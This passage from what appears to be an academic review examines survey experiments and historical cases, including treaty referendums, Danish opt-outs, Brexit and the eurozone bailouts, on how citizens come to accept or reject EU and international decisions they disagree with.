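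Whether people agreed with a decision mattered far more than any other factor. They rated decisions that matched their view 1.54 points higher than decisions that went against it. Ratings were 0.35 points higher when most EU citizens and most of the respondent's compatriots supported the decision than when both majorities opposed it. When the two majorities disagreed, the effect was about half as large. Ratings were 0.11 points lower if the respondent's government had voted against the decision. Neither the consultation nor the size of the majority in Parliament made a significant difference.

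Majority support raised the ratings as much among people who disliked a decision as among those who liked it. Hearing that most people want a rule therefore makes its opponents a little more accepting, but this offsets only about 23% of the drop in their ratings from disagreeing with it (0.35 ÷ 1.54). An EU-wide majority mattered about as much to respondents who saw themselves only as nationals of their country as to those who also felt European. This is some evidence against the argument that Europeans lack the common identity they would need to accept majority rule across the union.

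The team also timed answers to the opening questions, because people with firm views tend to answer faster. Majority support swayed the slower half of the sample more, which fits the idea that people without a settled opinion treat a majority as a sign that a decision is sensible. Many Europeans have no settled opinion on the merits of AI, so news of what most people want may affect their views of AI rules more than their views of refugee policy. That news could just as easily reduce acceptance of a rule that most people oppose.

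The gap of 1.54 points raises a question about what respondents meant by "legitimate". Someone who separated the EU's right to decide from the merits of the decision would have given similar ratings to decisions she liked and disliked. The researchers considered asking whether the EU should have the right to take each decision, but in a pretest the answers were closely tied to people's support for European integration in general. Asking about legitimacy thus tends to measure specific support, while asking about the right to decide tends to measure overall feelings about the EU, so neither question isolates the belief that the EU may bind people who disagree with it.

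There are other reasons for caution. Voters seldom get an undisputed account of what the majority wants, because both sides of a campaign usually claim to speak for it. The vignettes named no political parties, and they compared each decision with its opposite rather than with the status quo, although for AI the choice is often between a common rule and none.

### Do fair procedures win people over?

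Procedure seems to matter more in *Institutional sources of legitimacy for international organisations* (Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg, 2019). In autumn 2016, the study surveyed about 5,700 people in Germany, the Philippines, South Africa and the United States on the United Nations' handling of military conflicts, its handling of climate change, and the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial trouble. Most respondents read one flattering sentence about a body, for example that the UN "holds its meetings about military conflicts in public", and then rated their confidence in it from 0 to 10. A control group gave ratings without reading a sentence first.

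The sentences mentioned six qualities, three of procedure and three of performance, and each raised confidence. Good effects on democracy within countries raised it the most, by 0.53 points, followed by efficient decision-making (0.46), transparency (0.43), an equal distribution of benefits (0.38), effective problem-solving (0.37) and an equal say for all countries (0.26).

Respondents in this experiment, however, judged a body in general and did not have to weigh its good procedures against a decision they opposed. The gains are also modest. Transparency raised confidence by about 4% of the scale's length, while agreeing with an EU decision raised its legitimacy rating by about 26%. The two sets of results are therefore compatible. People think better of bodies that are open, efficient and fair, but these qualities do little to reconcile them to a decision they oppose, as Schmidt's theory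 of throughput legitimacy would predict.

Some of the gain may come just from reading something nice about an institution, though Dellmuth and colleagues doubt this because the effects differed so much between fields. Five of the six sentences raised confidence in the IMF, only the two about democracy did so for the UN's work on conflicts, and none had a significant effect for its work on climate change. The researchers suggest that people may demand more of a more powerful body, and the IMF has more power over states than the UN's climate body. They also suggest that people may know less about the IMF, or that the Paris climate agreement, then less than a year old, may already have settled many opinions. If the first explanation is right, people would hold a global AI body with binding powers to higher standards than one that only gives advice.

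### Does handing over power cost legitimacy?

Another team tested directly whether people object to international power by asking 1,600 people in Germany and 1,600 in the United States about global climate policy. Their vignettes varied how much authority lay above the state. In some, countries decided by majority vote instead of each having a veto, or international decisions took effect at home automatically. On average, neither change significantly affected how legitimate people thought the global institution was, even though they understood that their country would lose control over its climate policy. Their views of legitimacy followed their general impression of the institution's procedures and results.

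Dellmuth and Tallberg (2023), in *Communication about Authority and Purpose*, did find that people had less confidence in international organisations with extensive power. In May 2019 they showed about 2,000 people in each of the same two countries four pairs of imaginary organisations with randomly assigned features, and asked them to rate their confidence in each from 1 to 9. Organisations with "extensive power over member countries" scored 0.22 points lower in the United States and 0.18 lower in Germany than those with "limited" power. Those with "some" power scored no differently from those with "limited" power.

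Good procedures and results outweighed this loss. Publishing information about decisions rather than keeping it confidential added about 0.46 points in both countries. Giving citizens a say, rather than only powerful countries, added 0.55 in the United States and 0.63 in Germany. Solving most of the important problems rather than few of them added 0.29 and 0.39 respectively. An organisation with extensive power could thus make up for its unpopularity by being open, at least in principle. Compared with organisations meant to keep the peace, those meant to fight climate change scored 0.31 points lower in the United States, and those meant to promote free trade scored 0.40 lower in Germany.

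Dellmuth and Tallberg had expected people who dislike international cooperation to object most to extensive power. In the United States those people did not react to it, probably because they had already made up their minds, while people who were neutral or favourable did. In Germany attitudes to cooperation made no consistent difference to how people reacted.

Part of the disagreement between the two experiments may come from their wording. "Extensive power" sounds threatening and leaves readers to imagine the details, whereas majority voting is a specific procedure that also lets a country outvote others. Sample size may also explain some of it. Dellmuth and Tallberg asked each respondent to rate eight organisations, which gave them about 16,000 ratings per country before they left out inattentive respondents. The climate experiment had much less data, so it could have missed a small loss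 of legitimacy. If answers typically varied by 2 points around the average, two groups of 800 people would differ by 0.2 or more by chance about once in twenty comparisons. The climate experiment is good evidence against a large loss of legitimacy but cannot rule out one of the size that Dellmuth and Tallberg measured.

In a Dutch experiment, researchers showed 1,587 members of a nationally representative panel a mock online newspaper article about the national veto, which lets any member state block EU decisions in some fields. One version only explained the veto. The other also reported plans to abolish it and worries about losing national sovereignty. Readers of the second version were not significantly more negative about Dutch membership, the admission of new members or the EU's effect on Dutch independence. They were no keener to leave the EU and felt no more disgust at it.

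Among respondents with the most populist views, the effects were in the hostile direction but not statistically significant. The page layout, however, did change opinions. People who saw the article in the layout of De Telegraaf, a Eurosceptic tabloid, were more negative about membership, more in favour of leaving and more disgusted than those who saw it in the layout of de Volkskrant, a broadsheet friendlier to the EU. Yet about half of the respondents could not say which newspaper they had seen. The researchers had not predicted the layout effect, so it needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

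A plan to abolish the veto is also a remote threat, because it constrains nobody until other countries outvote the Netherlands on something that many Dutch people care about. The Dutch may be less afraid of that than people elsewhere because their country is a rich founding member. The experiment suggests that transferring power does not by itself provoke much anger, but it does not show how people would react the first time that power is used against their interests.

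### Do people come round once the EU has decided?

An EU decision can also change what people want. In *The responsive public*, Mikulaschek (2022) argues that most voters know little about the details of EU policy and rely on signals from institutions they trust. In August and September 2020, he surveyed about 2,550 people in each of Austria and Germany on two proposals, one for the EU to borrow €500 billion for the countries hardest hit by the coronavirus pandemic and one to move 40,000 refugees from southern Europe to other member states. Respondents were randomly assigned to read that the Council had adopted the proposal unanimously, had adopted it despite the dissent of a few small states, or had failed to adopt it because of a few vetoes or broad opposition.

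Adoption by the Council raised support for the proposals by 3 to 7 points on a 0–100 scale. The increase was 5 to 12 points among people who trusted the Council's judgement, and there was none among those who did not. A unanimous vote raised support for the recovery fund more than a divided one, but on refugees the difference was not significant. Telling some respondents which side most of their national parliament took did not weaken the effect of the Council's decision.

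Mikulaschek was able to check the result outside the laboratory because the European Council, the summit of EU leaders, agreed on a recovery fund on 21 July 2020 while Eurobarometer, the EU's regular opinion survey, was interviewing people across the continent. In nine countries that pay more into the EU budget than they receive, 5,418 people answered before the agreement and 4,220 afterwards. The share who prioritised aid for the hardest-hit regions was 1.5 percentage points higher afterwards. It was about 6 points higher among people who completely trusted the EU's judgement on the pandemic, and unchanged among those who lacked trust.

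People interviewed late in a survey may differ from those interviewed early, and other events that summer may have affected opinion. Mikulaschek found no major differences in background between the two groups, and opinion on free movement between countries, which was not on the summit's agenda, did not change. This makes the explanation plausible, though 1.5 points is a small effect for one of the largest financial decisions the EU had ever taken.

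In both the experiments and the summer's survey, distrustful respondents did not turn against a policy because the EU had adopted it, which is evidence against an automatic backlash. But the gap in support between them and trusting respondents widened. Mikulaschek thinks such gaps could later affect how people judge the EU itself, but he measured support for the policies, not the EU's public legitimacy.

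### Fines and frozen funds

Punishing a member state is a harder test of acceptance, because the decision goes against a whole country and its government has a strong incentive to say so. EU officials have long feared that people would rally round their government. In 2015 Frans Timmermans, then the Commission vice-president responsible for the rule of law, argued that the diplomatic sanctions other member states imposed on Austria in 2000 had "completely backfired".

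An experiment in autumn 2020 tested whether a government can turn people against such sanctions by blaming the EU. About 12,000 people in Denmark, France, Germany, Hungary, Poland and Spain imagined that the EU had accused their country of breaking its rules on democracy and the rule of law, and that their government had defended itself. In some versions the government also accused the EU of illegitimate interference. That accusation reduced support for sanctions by about 0.1 points on a six-point scale. Opposition supporters reacted to it, but government supporters, who were already much more sceptical of sanctions, did not.

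The accusation had no significant effect when the EU's claim rested on a complaint by the country's own citizens or on the findings of independent experts. It had a stronger effect when the claim came from the Commission. These comparisons need care, since an effect of 0.1 can be significant in one group and not in another even if the two hardly differ. In Poland and Hungary, the accusation made no difference. The researchers attribute this to people there having heard it from their governments for years and no longer needing the reminder.

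Researchers have studied the EU's sanctions most closely in Poland. After 2015 the governing party, Law and Justice, took control of much of the judiciary, and in October 2021 the Court of Justice fined Poland €1 million a day for refusing to suspend a new disciplinary chamber for judges. Toshkov, Mazepus and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcement and public opinion*, surveyed 1,200 Poles in July 2022, when the fines had passed €200 million. All six groups read the facts of the case, and five also each read a different argument: that the sanctions could lead to Poland's exit from the EU, that the procedure was fair, that it was unfair, that the EU could use such sanctions to enforce other norms in future, or that most Poles valued independent courts.

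Respondents then said whether the sanctions were justified, whether they supported them, and whether Poland should obey and pay. The group that read no argument averaged 4.4 on a scale from 1 to 7, slightly on the EU's side. Only the news that most Poles valued independent courts had a detectable effect. It raised the average by 0.29 points, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, and by 0.39 among respondents who had understood the text. The effect appeared only among people already inclined to accept the sanctions, and it shrank and was no longer significant once the analysis controlled for party, identity and support for integration. Because the study tested five arguments, there was also a fair chance that one would seem to work by luck.

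Existing loyalties mattered much more. People who felt exclusively Polish or cared less about the rule of law rated the sanctions about 2 points lower than the rest. Compared with people who had voted for other parties or not at all, voters for parties that backed the courts rated the sanctions about a point higher, and voters for Law and Justice or the far-right Confederation rated them about 0.7 lower. These groups already differed before the survey, so the gaps show who accepts EU sanctions but not what would change their minds. Only about 200 people received each argument, so Toshkov and colleagues would probably have missed any effect smaller than a third of a point.

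A year later, *Enforcing the Rule of Law in the EU* (Stiansen, Naurin and colleagues, 2023) also tested whether EU pressure made Poles rally round their government. The survey took place four months before a parliamentary election, while the EU was withholding billions of euros in grants and loans until the government restored judicial independence. Some respondents read about the withheld money, and some also read the government's reply. Neither text turned people against the judicial changes or made them rally round the government. Three days after the survey began, the Commission opened a case against a Polish law widely seen as an attack on the opposition. Approval of the EU and of Polish institutions was no different between people interviewed before and after that news.

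Stiansen and colleagues warn against reading this as proof that sanctions have no effect. Many respondents paid little attention to the text, and most already knew about the dispute, so the experiment gave them little new information. People who saw the EU as a strong critic of the judicial changes were somewhat more likely to oppose them, the opposite of a rally effect. But this may be because opponents followed the EU's criticism more closely.

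In the most recent of these experiments, Blauberger, Makaradze and Spilker (2026, *International sanctions and domestic backlash*) asked people in Hungary, Poland and Bulgaria to judge packages that combined a design for EU sanctions with a justification and a list of supporters. Support rose when the procedure was fair, when the sanctions were justified as protecting the rule of law, and when the domestic opposition endorsed them. The justification and the endorsement seemed to matter as much as fair procedure.

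Toshkov and colleagues had found that arguments about fairness had no effect. The results probably differ because their respondents already had an opinion of a real fine, which one more paragraph about its procedure could hardly change. Respondents in the later experiment judged hypothetical packages with the procedure set out in front of them. Fairness may therefore help most before a dispute starts, when people have not yet taken a side.

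Domestic support helped in all three places where researchers tested it, whether it came from complaining citizens, the opposition or the Polish public's attachment to its courts. But such support is hard to get in practice. Blauberger, Makaradze and Spilker point out in *In defense of international sanctions*, an earlier draft of their paper, that opposition parties avoid openly endorsing sanctions for fear that voters will see them as traitors to the national interest.

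### Why the results differ

The experiments used different scales, so the table also gives each effect as a share of the distance between the lowest and highest possible answers. This allows only a rough comparison, because answers vary more on some scales than on others.

| What changed | Experiment | Effect | Share of scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| The decision matches the respondent's own view | EU decisions, five countries | +1.54 (scale 1–7) | 26% |
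| Majorities in the EU and at home support it instead of opposing it | EU decisions, five countries | +0.35 (1–7) | 6% |
| The respondent's government voted against it | EU decisions, five countries | −0.11 (1–7) | 2% |
| A global body has one good quality | Dellmuth and colleagues | +0.26 to +0.53 (0–10) | 3–5% |
| A global body has extensive instead of limited power | Dellmuth and Tallberg | −0.18 to −0.22 (1–9) | 2–3% |
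| The government accuses the EU of interference | EU sanctions, six countries | −0.1 (1–6) | 2% |
| Most Poles value independent courts | Toshkov and colleagues | +0.29 (1–7) | 5% |

Only agreement with the decision itself has more than a small effect. Much of the apparent disagreement over whether procedure or authority "matters" comes from whether a small effect was statistically significant, which depends heavily on the number of ratings. The experiments also differ in how much respondents already knew. New information affected people more when the body was unfamiliar, like the IMF, or imaginary than when the information concerned a real dispute that had been in the Polish news for years.

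People who dislike what a supranational rule requires are therefore a greater danger to it than people who object to where it was made. Being outvoted lowered an EU decision's rating by 0.11 points, and adding the effect of opposition among the respondent's compatriots brings the total to only about 0.3. These are averages, though, and a small group that cares a great deal about sovereignty could react much more strongly without shifting them much.

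### What a single survey cannot show

Easton expected diffuse support to change over many years, but a survey experiment measures the reaction to one description seconds after the respondent reads it. Dellmuth and colleagues think their estimates are probably too low for this reason, because in real life people encounter an institution's good or bad qualities repeatedly. Survey experiments can also overstate effects, because they make every respondent notice a decision that most people would otherwise never have heard of.

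These experiments are consistent with both steady erosion of support and almost no lasting damage, because none of them measured how quickly each reaction fades. For example, if support for EU sanctions fell by 0.1 points every time a government accused the EU of interference, and the effect never faded, ten such disputes would lower support by a full point. If half of the accumulated loss faded before each new dispute, the total loss would never exceed 0.2 points.

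The experiments are also poorly suited to studying people who always get decisions they oppose. In the five-country study, about one respondent in 32, or some 130 people, faced five decisions that by chance all went against their views. Those decisions were invented and presented within a few minutes, which is not much like living under unwanted laws for ten years.

Studies of real events can avoid some of the artificiality of survey experiments. In *The Effects of EU Enforcement on EU attitudes*, Toshkov extends Mikulaschek's before-and-after method to all relevant Commission infringement cases and court decisions from 2010 to 2025. He matches their dates with international opinion surveys and compares answers in the affected country before and after each decision. Survey experiments tell respondents about a decision, whereas here people respond only if the news reaches them. But the method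 finds abrupt changes, so a slow loss of goodwill over several decisions would look like an existing trend.

The decisions in these experiments were invented, so no respondent had lived through a campaign against them. The closest any experiment came was one sentence in which a government accused the EU of interference, in a neutral tone that Polish and Hungarian ministers rarely used. The Polish surveys came after years of real accusations, when most people had already taken a side.

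## What happened when voters rejected EU treaties?

Since 1992, voters in member states have rejected a new EU treaty five times. Referendums on these treaties come after months of campaigning, and a rejection can stop the treaty.

Unlike ordinary EU laws, changes to the founding treaties must be ratified by every member state, so a No in one country blocks them for all. In *If at First You Don’t Succeed*, De Búrca (2011) attributes the EU's habit of asking voters again mainly to this requirement. Norwegians voted against joining in 1972 and 1994, and the Swiss rejected a looser association in 1992. Nobody pressed either country to reconsider, because its refusal did not stop other countries from going ahead.

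### Five rejections

The Maastricht Treaty turned the European Community into the European Union and set out the steps to a single currency. The Nice Treaty prepared the EU's institutions for new members from eastern Europe. The Constitution would have replaced the existing treaties with one text, and the Lisbon Treaty later kept most of its content.

| Vote | Treaty | No | Turnout | What followed |
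|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark, 2 June 1992 | Maastricht | 50.7% | 83.1% | Four opt-outs, then 56.7% Yes in May 1993 |
| Ireland, 7 June 2001 | Nice | 53.9% | 34.8% | Declarations on neutrality, then 62.9% Yes in October 2002 |
| France, 29 May 2005 | Constitution | 54.7% | 69.4% | Parliament ratified the Lisbon Treaty in February 2008 |
| Netherlands, 1 June 2005 | Constitution | 61.5% | 63.3% | Parliament ratified the Lisbon Treaty in July 2008 |
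| Ireland, 12 June 2008 | Lisbon | 53.4% | 53.1% | Legal guarantees, then 67.1% Yes in October 2009 |

Many of these voters voted No for reasons other than the EU's right to rule. Startin and Krouwel, in *Euroscepticism Re-galvanized*, report that 31% of French No voters feared for jobs and 26% thought the French economy too weak, while only 5% mentioned national sovereignty. Much of the French campaign concerned a draft directive on services that was not part of the Constitution, and a fictional "Polish plumber" who would undercut French plumbers. Dutch No voters most often complained of a lack of information (32%), followed by loss of sovereignty (19%). The format of the question matters, though. When a French exit poll listed eight reasons and let people pick several, 32% of No voters said the Constitution threatened France's national identity.

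### What leaders offered in return

After the Danish vote, most of Denmark's parties agreed on a compromise, which EU leaders accepted at Edinburgh in December 1992. Denmark would stay out of the single currency, defence cooperation, EU citizenship and supranational cooperation on justice and policing. De Búrca explains that the agreement bound the member states under international law but interpreted the treaty instead of amending it. A protocol to the rejected treaty had already given Denmark the right to stay out of the single currency.

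The Carnegie Endowment (2015) calls the concessions to Denmark and Ireland mainly symbolic. That seems too harsh for at least one of the Danish opt-outs, which kept Denmark out of EU decisions on military cooperation 235 times between 1993 and 2022 (Pedersen, Beach and colleagues, 2023, *Danish defense opt-out referendum, 1 June 2022*).

Irish voters rejected the Nice Treaty in 2001 and approved it in 2002. Before the second vote, Ireland and the other EU governments declared that the treaty did not threaten Irish military neutrality, though it had never threatened it. The declaration probably changed few minds, because No voters made up about 19% of the electorate in 2001 (53.9% of a 34.8% turnout) and about 18% in 2002. The treaty passed because turnout rose to 49.5% and almost all of the additional votes were for Yes.

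Opposition to the Lisbon Treaty shrank between the two votes, from about 28% of the Irish electorate to 19%. In June 2009 EU leaders guaranteed that the treaty would not affect Ireland's abortion law, control of its taxes or neutrality, and promised to write this into a later protocol. They also made a real concession by agreeing that every member state would keep a commissioner, although the treaty had envisaged a smaller Commission.

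Atikcan (2015), in *Asking the public twice*, interviewed 38 campaigners in Denmark and Ireland and found that Yes campaigns won second votes by pointing to guarantees on the subjects No campaigners had raised and by making another rejection sound dangerous. Denmark's Liberal Party replaced "Vote Yes!" with "Go for the safe choice, you will not get another chance". Irish voters who knew of the guarantees on tax and the commissioner were more likely to vote Yes in 2009. But Atikcan also found that people switched because they thought well of EU membership and expected a Yes to ease Ireland's economic problems. Ireland's banking system had nearly collapsed between the two votes, so it is hard to say how much the guarantees alone would have swayed voters.

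After voters in France and the Netherlands, two founding members, rejected the EU Constitution by clear margins, EU leaders dropped it, and neither country held a second referendum. The Lisbon Treaty, which replaced it, left out the EU flag and anthem but kept most of the substance. Ten governments had planned referendums on the Constitution, and nine of them avoided one on Lisbon. The drafters changed 11 clauses so that Denmark's justice ministry could rule that the Danish constitution did not require a vote.

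### Contempt or negotiation?

Critics regard second votes as a refusal to accept the first result. They can point out that leaders repeat only the votes they lose. French voters approved the Maastricht Treaty in 1992 by about 51%, and no government suggested that such a narrow result needed confirming. De Búrca also calls the practice "unsatisfactory and unsustainable", partly because nobody knows how much weight the Court of Justice would give to a guarantee that does not change the treaty's text.

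The case for a second vote is that a country with about 1% of the EU's population can otherwise block a treaty that every other member wants. Asking its voters what they object to, responding to the objection and letting them vote again is how negotiations normally work. During the first Lisbon campaign, Irish opponents told voters that a rejection would win a better deal, and it did. Atikcan sees this as a new source of bargaining power for small states. Voters could also say no a second time, as the Norwegians did.

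The Danish case fits this reading best, because the opt-outs covered the things No campaigners had warned about and had practical effects for decades. The charge of contempt best fits France and the Netherlands, where nobody asked voters whether the new text met their objections. Even in France the charge needs qualifying, because Nicolas Sarkozy won the 2007 presidential election after telling voters he would have parliament ratify a shorter treaty, while his opponent, Ségolène Royal, promised another referendum. But voters choose a president for many reasons, so his victory was weak evidence that they had changed their minds about the treaty.

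### Did France and the Netherlands turn against the EU?

In *Voter Disenchantment in the Aftermath of the 2005 EU Constitutional Referendum*, Ruiz, Linsi and Jaupart (2023) compared election results in about 33,000 French communes, the smallest unit of local government, controlling for factors including income, education, unemployment and earlier voting. Where the No share in 2005 was 10 percentage points higher, turnout in the 2009 European election was about 0.6 points lower. The gap shrank to 0.25 points in 2014 and was gone by 2019. Blank votes followed a similar pattern. With the same 10-point difference in the No share, parties of the far left and far right did 1.9 points better in 2009 and 3 points better in 2014.

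Ruiz and colleagues attribute these differences to the decision to bypass the referendum, but their method cannot show this. Every commune experienced the same bypass, so the method can only compare communes by the strength of their original No vote. Places that voted No may have been moving away from the main parties for reasons that earlier election results don't fully capture. The timing also fits poorly, because lower turnout already appears in the 2007 presidential and parliamentary elections, before France had ratified anything. If anger at the bypass were the main cause, the fringe parties' gains should have faded with time, but they grew. Ruiz and colleagues accept that other factors may have taken over.

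Their survey evidence is more useful for showing whom voters blamed. Between 2000 and 2006, satisfaction with the way democracy worked in France fell by 0.4 points on a four-point scale in regions that had rejected the Constitution, and by half as much in regions that had accepted the Constitution. Satisfaction with democracy in the EU changed less and showed no clear trend. French voters seem to have held their own politicians responsible, as Germans did over mad cow disease. The riots in French suburbs in the autumn of 2005, rather than anything to do with Europe, may explain some of the fall.

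Startin and Krouwel call 2005 a turning point for Euroscepticism in both France and the Netherlands. They note that Dutch parties opposed to the Constitution made large gains in the 2006 election. The Socialist Party rose from 6.3% to 16.6% of the vote, a small Protestant party rose from 2.1% to 4%, and Geert Wilders's new Party for Freedom won 5.9%. Together these parties gained 18 points, but the List Pim Fortuyn, which had also campaigned for a No, fell from 5.7% to almost nothing, so the net gain was nearer 13 points.

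There is little evidence that the referendum caused this shift. In Startin and Krouwel's own figures, the share of less educated people who called EU membership a bad thing rose suddenly in 2004, a year before either country voted. Radical-right parties also grew in Austria and Sweden, which held no referendum on the Constitution. Despite any remaining resentment in the Netherlands, the Dutch were among the Europeans most willing to trust the EU on AI in Pew's 2025 survey.

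In April 2016 Dutch voters rejected another EU agreement, a treaty with Ukraine, in an advisory referendum, with 61% voting against on a turnout of 32%. The government obtained a declaration on what the treaty did not promise Ukraine and then ratified the treaty. In 2018 the Dutch parliament abolished the law that had allowed citizens to call such votes.

### Thirty years of Danish opt-outs

Danish voters have kept most of the opt-outs they won in 1992. In 2000, 53.2% voted against joining the euro. In December 2015, 53.1% voted against letting parliament decide case by case which EU laws on justice and policing to join. The opt-out on citizenship lost its practical importance in the 1990s, when the EU wrote into its treaties that EU citizenship does not replace national citizenship.

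Denmark has abolished only its defence opt-out, which had lasted 29 years. On 1 June 2022, just over three months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, 66.9% voted to abolish it, on a turnout of 65.8%. Pedersen and colleagues interviewed 1,249 voters before and after the campaign and found that Danes had not become keener on integration, since a majority in both 2015 and 2022 did not want "more EU". Supporters of abolition mainly wanted to show solidarity with their neighbours and to gain influence. Denmark would give up little control, because EU defence decisions require unanimity and it would keep a veto.

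Pedersen and colleagues doubt that Danes would also give up their opt-outs from the euro and justice policy, where other countries can outvote Denmark. Majority voting mattered little in the climate experiment, but Danes appear to care about it in real referendums. The comparison with defence is uncertain, because the war in Ukraine made defence more urgent than the euro or police cooperation had been.

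Opt-outs seem to make the EU more acceptable to the people most hostile to it. The 2015 referendum happened to fall in the middle of a Eurobarometer survey, allowing a before-and-after comparison like Mikulaschek's. After the vote, supporters of Eurosceptic fringe parties were 12.5 percentage points more likely to say that their voice counted in the EU, while the answers of pro-European parties' supporters hardly changed. Easton's theory would predict this for people who usually lose and have finally won. Schimmelfennig and Schraff (2020), in *Does differentiated integration improve citizens’ assessment of the European Union?*, point out that the referendum is a single case, and the survey captured only the first reaction.

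However, opt-outs do not make people want more integration. *How differentiated integration shapes the constraining dissensus* (Malang and Schraff, 2024) covers every voluntary treaty opt-out in the EU from 1994 to 2018, and compares countries that had just obtained one with countries that had a similar recent history but had not. For about two years after an opt-out, the public's preferred speed of integration was 0.13 points lower on a seven-point scale, and parties' election programmes became more Eurosceptic. Some of the opt-outs were too obscure for most people to have noticed, and the study uses estimates of public opinion in years without a survey.

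These findings are compatible, because people can think the EU listens to them and still want it to do less. The study by Vergioglou and Hegewald (2022) is consistent with this. According to Malang and Schraff's summary, support for the EU rose when countries got opt-outs they wanted. It fell when other members refused an opt-out, as with the Czech request on the Charter of Fundamental Rights, or excluded a country, as with Romania and Bulgaria and the Schengen area of passport-free travel. The right to stay out may therefore matter more for public legitimacy than how much people like integration.

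### Brexit

Malang and Schraff see Brexit as an extreme case of opt-outs creating demand for more opt-outs. The United Kingdom obtained new opt-outs in nine of the years they studied, more than any other country, and then left the EU. But Denmark obtained new ones in eight years and Sweden in seven, and both are still members.

On 23 June 2016, 51.9% of British voters chose to leave the EU, on a turnout of 72%. Explanations based on sovereignty rely largely on what voters said. In Lord Ashcroft's referendum-day poll of about 12,000 voters, 49% of Leave voters said their main reason was that decisions about the UK should be taken in the UK. Another 33% chose control over immigration and borders. The two reasons overlap, since free movement of workers was the EU rule that most visibly stopped British governments from doing what many voters wanted. Economic explanations rely on where people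 lived. Colantone and Stanig found more support for Leave in regions hurt most by Chinese imports, and Fetzer linked Leave support to welfare cuts after 2010. If these studies are right, some people voted against the EU because of losses that its rules had not caused.

Prime Minister David Cameron had tried the Danish method before the referendum. In February 2016 EU leaders gave him a binding decision of the same legal type as the Edinburgh Agreement. The decision exempted Britain from "ever closer union" and let it restrict benefits for new arrivals. The Danish opt-outs had met the main objections of No campaigners, but Cameron's deal did not let Britain limit how many people came, which was the biggest objection of Leave campaigners.

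Opinion elsewhere moved towards the EU. In the European Parliament's surveys, the share of people who called their country's membership a good thing rose from 53% in 2016 to 62% in 2018. Marine Le Pen stopped campaigning to take France out of the euro after she lost the 2017 presidential election. The difficulties of Britain's exit probably deterred others, but falling unemployment across the EU in those years could also have improved its image.

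### How far each backlash got

Britain is the only one of these countries where all six steps towards a backlash occurred, and even there the economic evidence suggests that some of the blame was misplaced. Elsewhere the constraint had not yet taken effect, because voters were judging powers that the EU did not yet have. A referendum draws attention to a treaty, though this failed in Ireland in 2001, when about two-thirds of the electorate did not vote. It also makes mobilisation easier, because opponents on the left and right need to agree only on voting No. Governments can use referendums too, as Hungary's did in 2016 against refugee quotas.

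Voters in all five rejections felt real dislike, though often of something other than the treaty. Their blame was most clearly misplaced in France. Each No vote delayed or killed a treaty, but outside Britain the consequences were concessions and redrafting. The organisations that won the referendums did not always last. Libertas, which led much of the Irish campaign against the Lisbon Treaty in 2008, failed to win a seat in Ireland in the European election a year later.

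## Did the eurozone bailouts damage trust in democracy?

The eurozone bailouts, which began in 2010, were a harder test of public legitimacy than the EU treaties. They changed wages, pensions and taxes, which most people notice, and elections seemed to have little effect on the bailouts. Voters who rejected a treaty usually won at least a concession or a new draft, but when Greek voters rejected the conditions of a loan in July 2015, their government agreed to similar ones eight days later.

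### What the lenders required

In spring 2010 investors doubted that Greece could repay its debts and would lend to it only at very high interest rates. On 3 May the government signed a memorandum of understanding with the European Commission, the European Central Bank (ECB) and the IMF, together known as the troika. Eurozone governments and the IMF promised €110 billion in instalments. In return, Greece had to cut public-sector pay and pensions, raise taxes and loosen its labour laws, and troika officials checked its progress before each payment.

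Ireland signed a similar agreement in November 2010, Portugal in May 2011 and Cyprus in 2013. Spain borrowed in 2012, but only for its banks. Italy took no loan, but in 2011 the ECB's president secretly wrote to the Italian and Spanish heads of government to demand reforms, as Devine and Turnbull-Dugarte recount in *Economic Interventions, Economic Perceptions and Political Support During the Eurozone Crisis*.

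A country with its own currency can let it fall in such a crisis, which makes the country's exports cheaper almost at once. The pound lost about 22% of its value between 2007 and 2009. Greece shared the euro with Germany, so it could become cheaper only if Greek wages and prices fell, a process economists call internal devaluation. The Greek economy shrank by about a quarter, and unemployment passed 27% in 2013.

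Greece signed each memorandum and could have refused the money, so the conditions were not strictly a supranational rule. *How the Euro divides the union* (Armingeon, Guthmann and Weisstanner, 2016) nevertheless describes the policies as externally imposed, because a country that wanted to keep the euro and honour its debts had no alternative. *Bailed-out governments did not lose policy-making discretion during the Eurozone crisis* (Moury, Ladi and colleagues) argues that this exaggerates the governments' weakness, since ministers resisted, shaped or reversed some of the troika's demands. But ministers can win concessions without changing a programme's overall direction, which voters are more likely to notice.

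### The Greek referendum

Alexis Tsipras's left-wing party, Syriza, won the Greek election of January 2015 by promising to end the bailout terms. After five months of failed negotiations, Tsipras called a referendum on whether to accept the lenders' latest proposals. The ECB then refused to raise its limit on emergency lending to Greek banks, and the government closed the banks and restricted cash withdrawals to €60 a day. On 5 July, 61.3% voted No, on a turnout of 62.5%. On 13 July Tsipras and the other eurozone leaders agreed on terms for a third loan, of up to €86 billion, which included pension cuts, tax rises and a fund for selling state assets.

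Armingeon and colleagues call this the clearest example of lost input legitimacy. The other governments could reply that they had voters too, many of whom did not want to lend Greece anything, and that Greeks could reject a loan's terms but could not oblige other countries to lend. This is a good defence of the lenders, but it is less convincing for the ECB, which no voter can remove. Its decision about the banks meant that Greeks, most of whom wanted to keep the euro, risked losing it as well as the loan.

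Greece went through the first five steps towards a backlash. The conditions constrained the government, everyone noticed them, and most voters disliked them. Voters blamed both the lenders and the national parties that had accepted the conditions. Pasok, the socialist party that accepted the first memorandum, fell from 44% of the vote in 2009 to 13% in May 2012. Syriza mobilised the anger well enough to take power, but its victory had little consequence. Greece kept the euro and the conditions, and Syriza won another election in September 2015 after accepting them. Turnout fell from about 64% in January to about 57% in September, so some voters may have concluded that voting was pointless.

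### Imposition or recession?

The Eurobarometer regularly measures how satisfied people are with the way democracy works in their country. In Spain, almost three quarters were satisfied in 2005 but fewer than 20% were ten years later, according to Christmann and Torcal's *The Political and Economic Causes of Satisfaction with Democracy in Spain*.

Researchers disagree about what caused such falls in trust. Some blame lost autonomy, arguing that people withdrew support because outsiders were making decisions instead of their elected government, which is a failure of input legitimacy. Others blame bad results, arguing that people withdrew support because they lost jobs and income, a failure of output legitimacy, and would have been just as unhappy if their own parliament had caused the same losses. Countries needed bailouts because their economies were in trouble, so the two causes occurred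 together and are hard to separate.

Armingeon and Guthmann (2014), in *Democracy in crisis?*, studied the years 2007 to 2011 and concluded that recession lowered satisfaction with democracy and that outside imposition lowered it further. Their public summary, *The handling of the Eurozone crisis has undermined confidence in democracy across Europe* (2014), counts both the troika's demands and pressure from financial markets as imposition. However, Ruiz-Rufino and Alonso (2017) point out in *Democracy without Choice* that the effect of the IMF's conditions was at most weakly significant once the analysis controlled for austerity.

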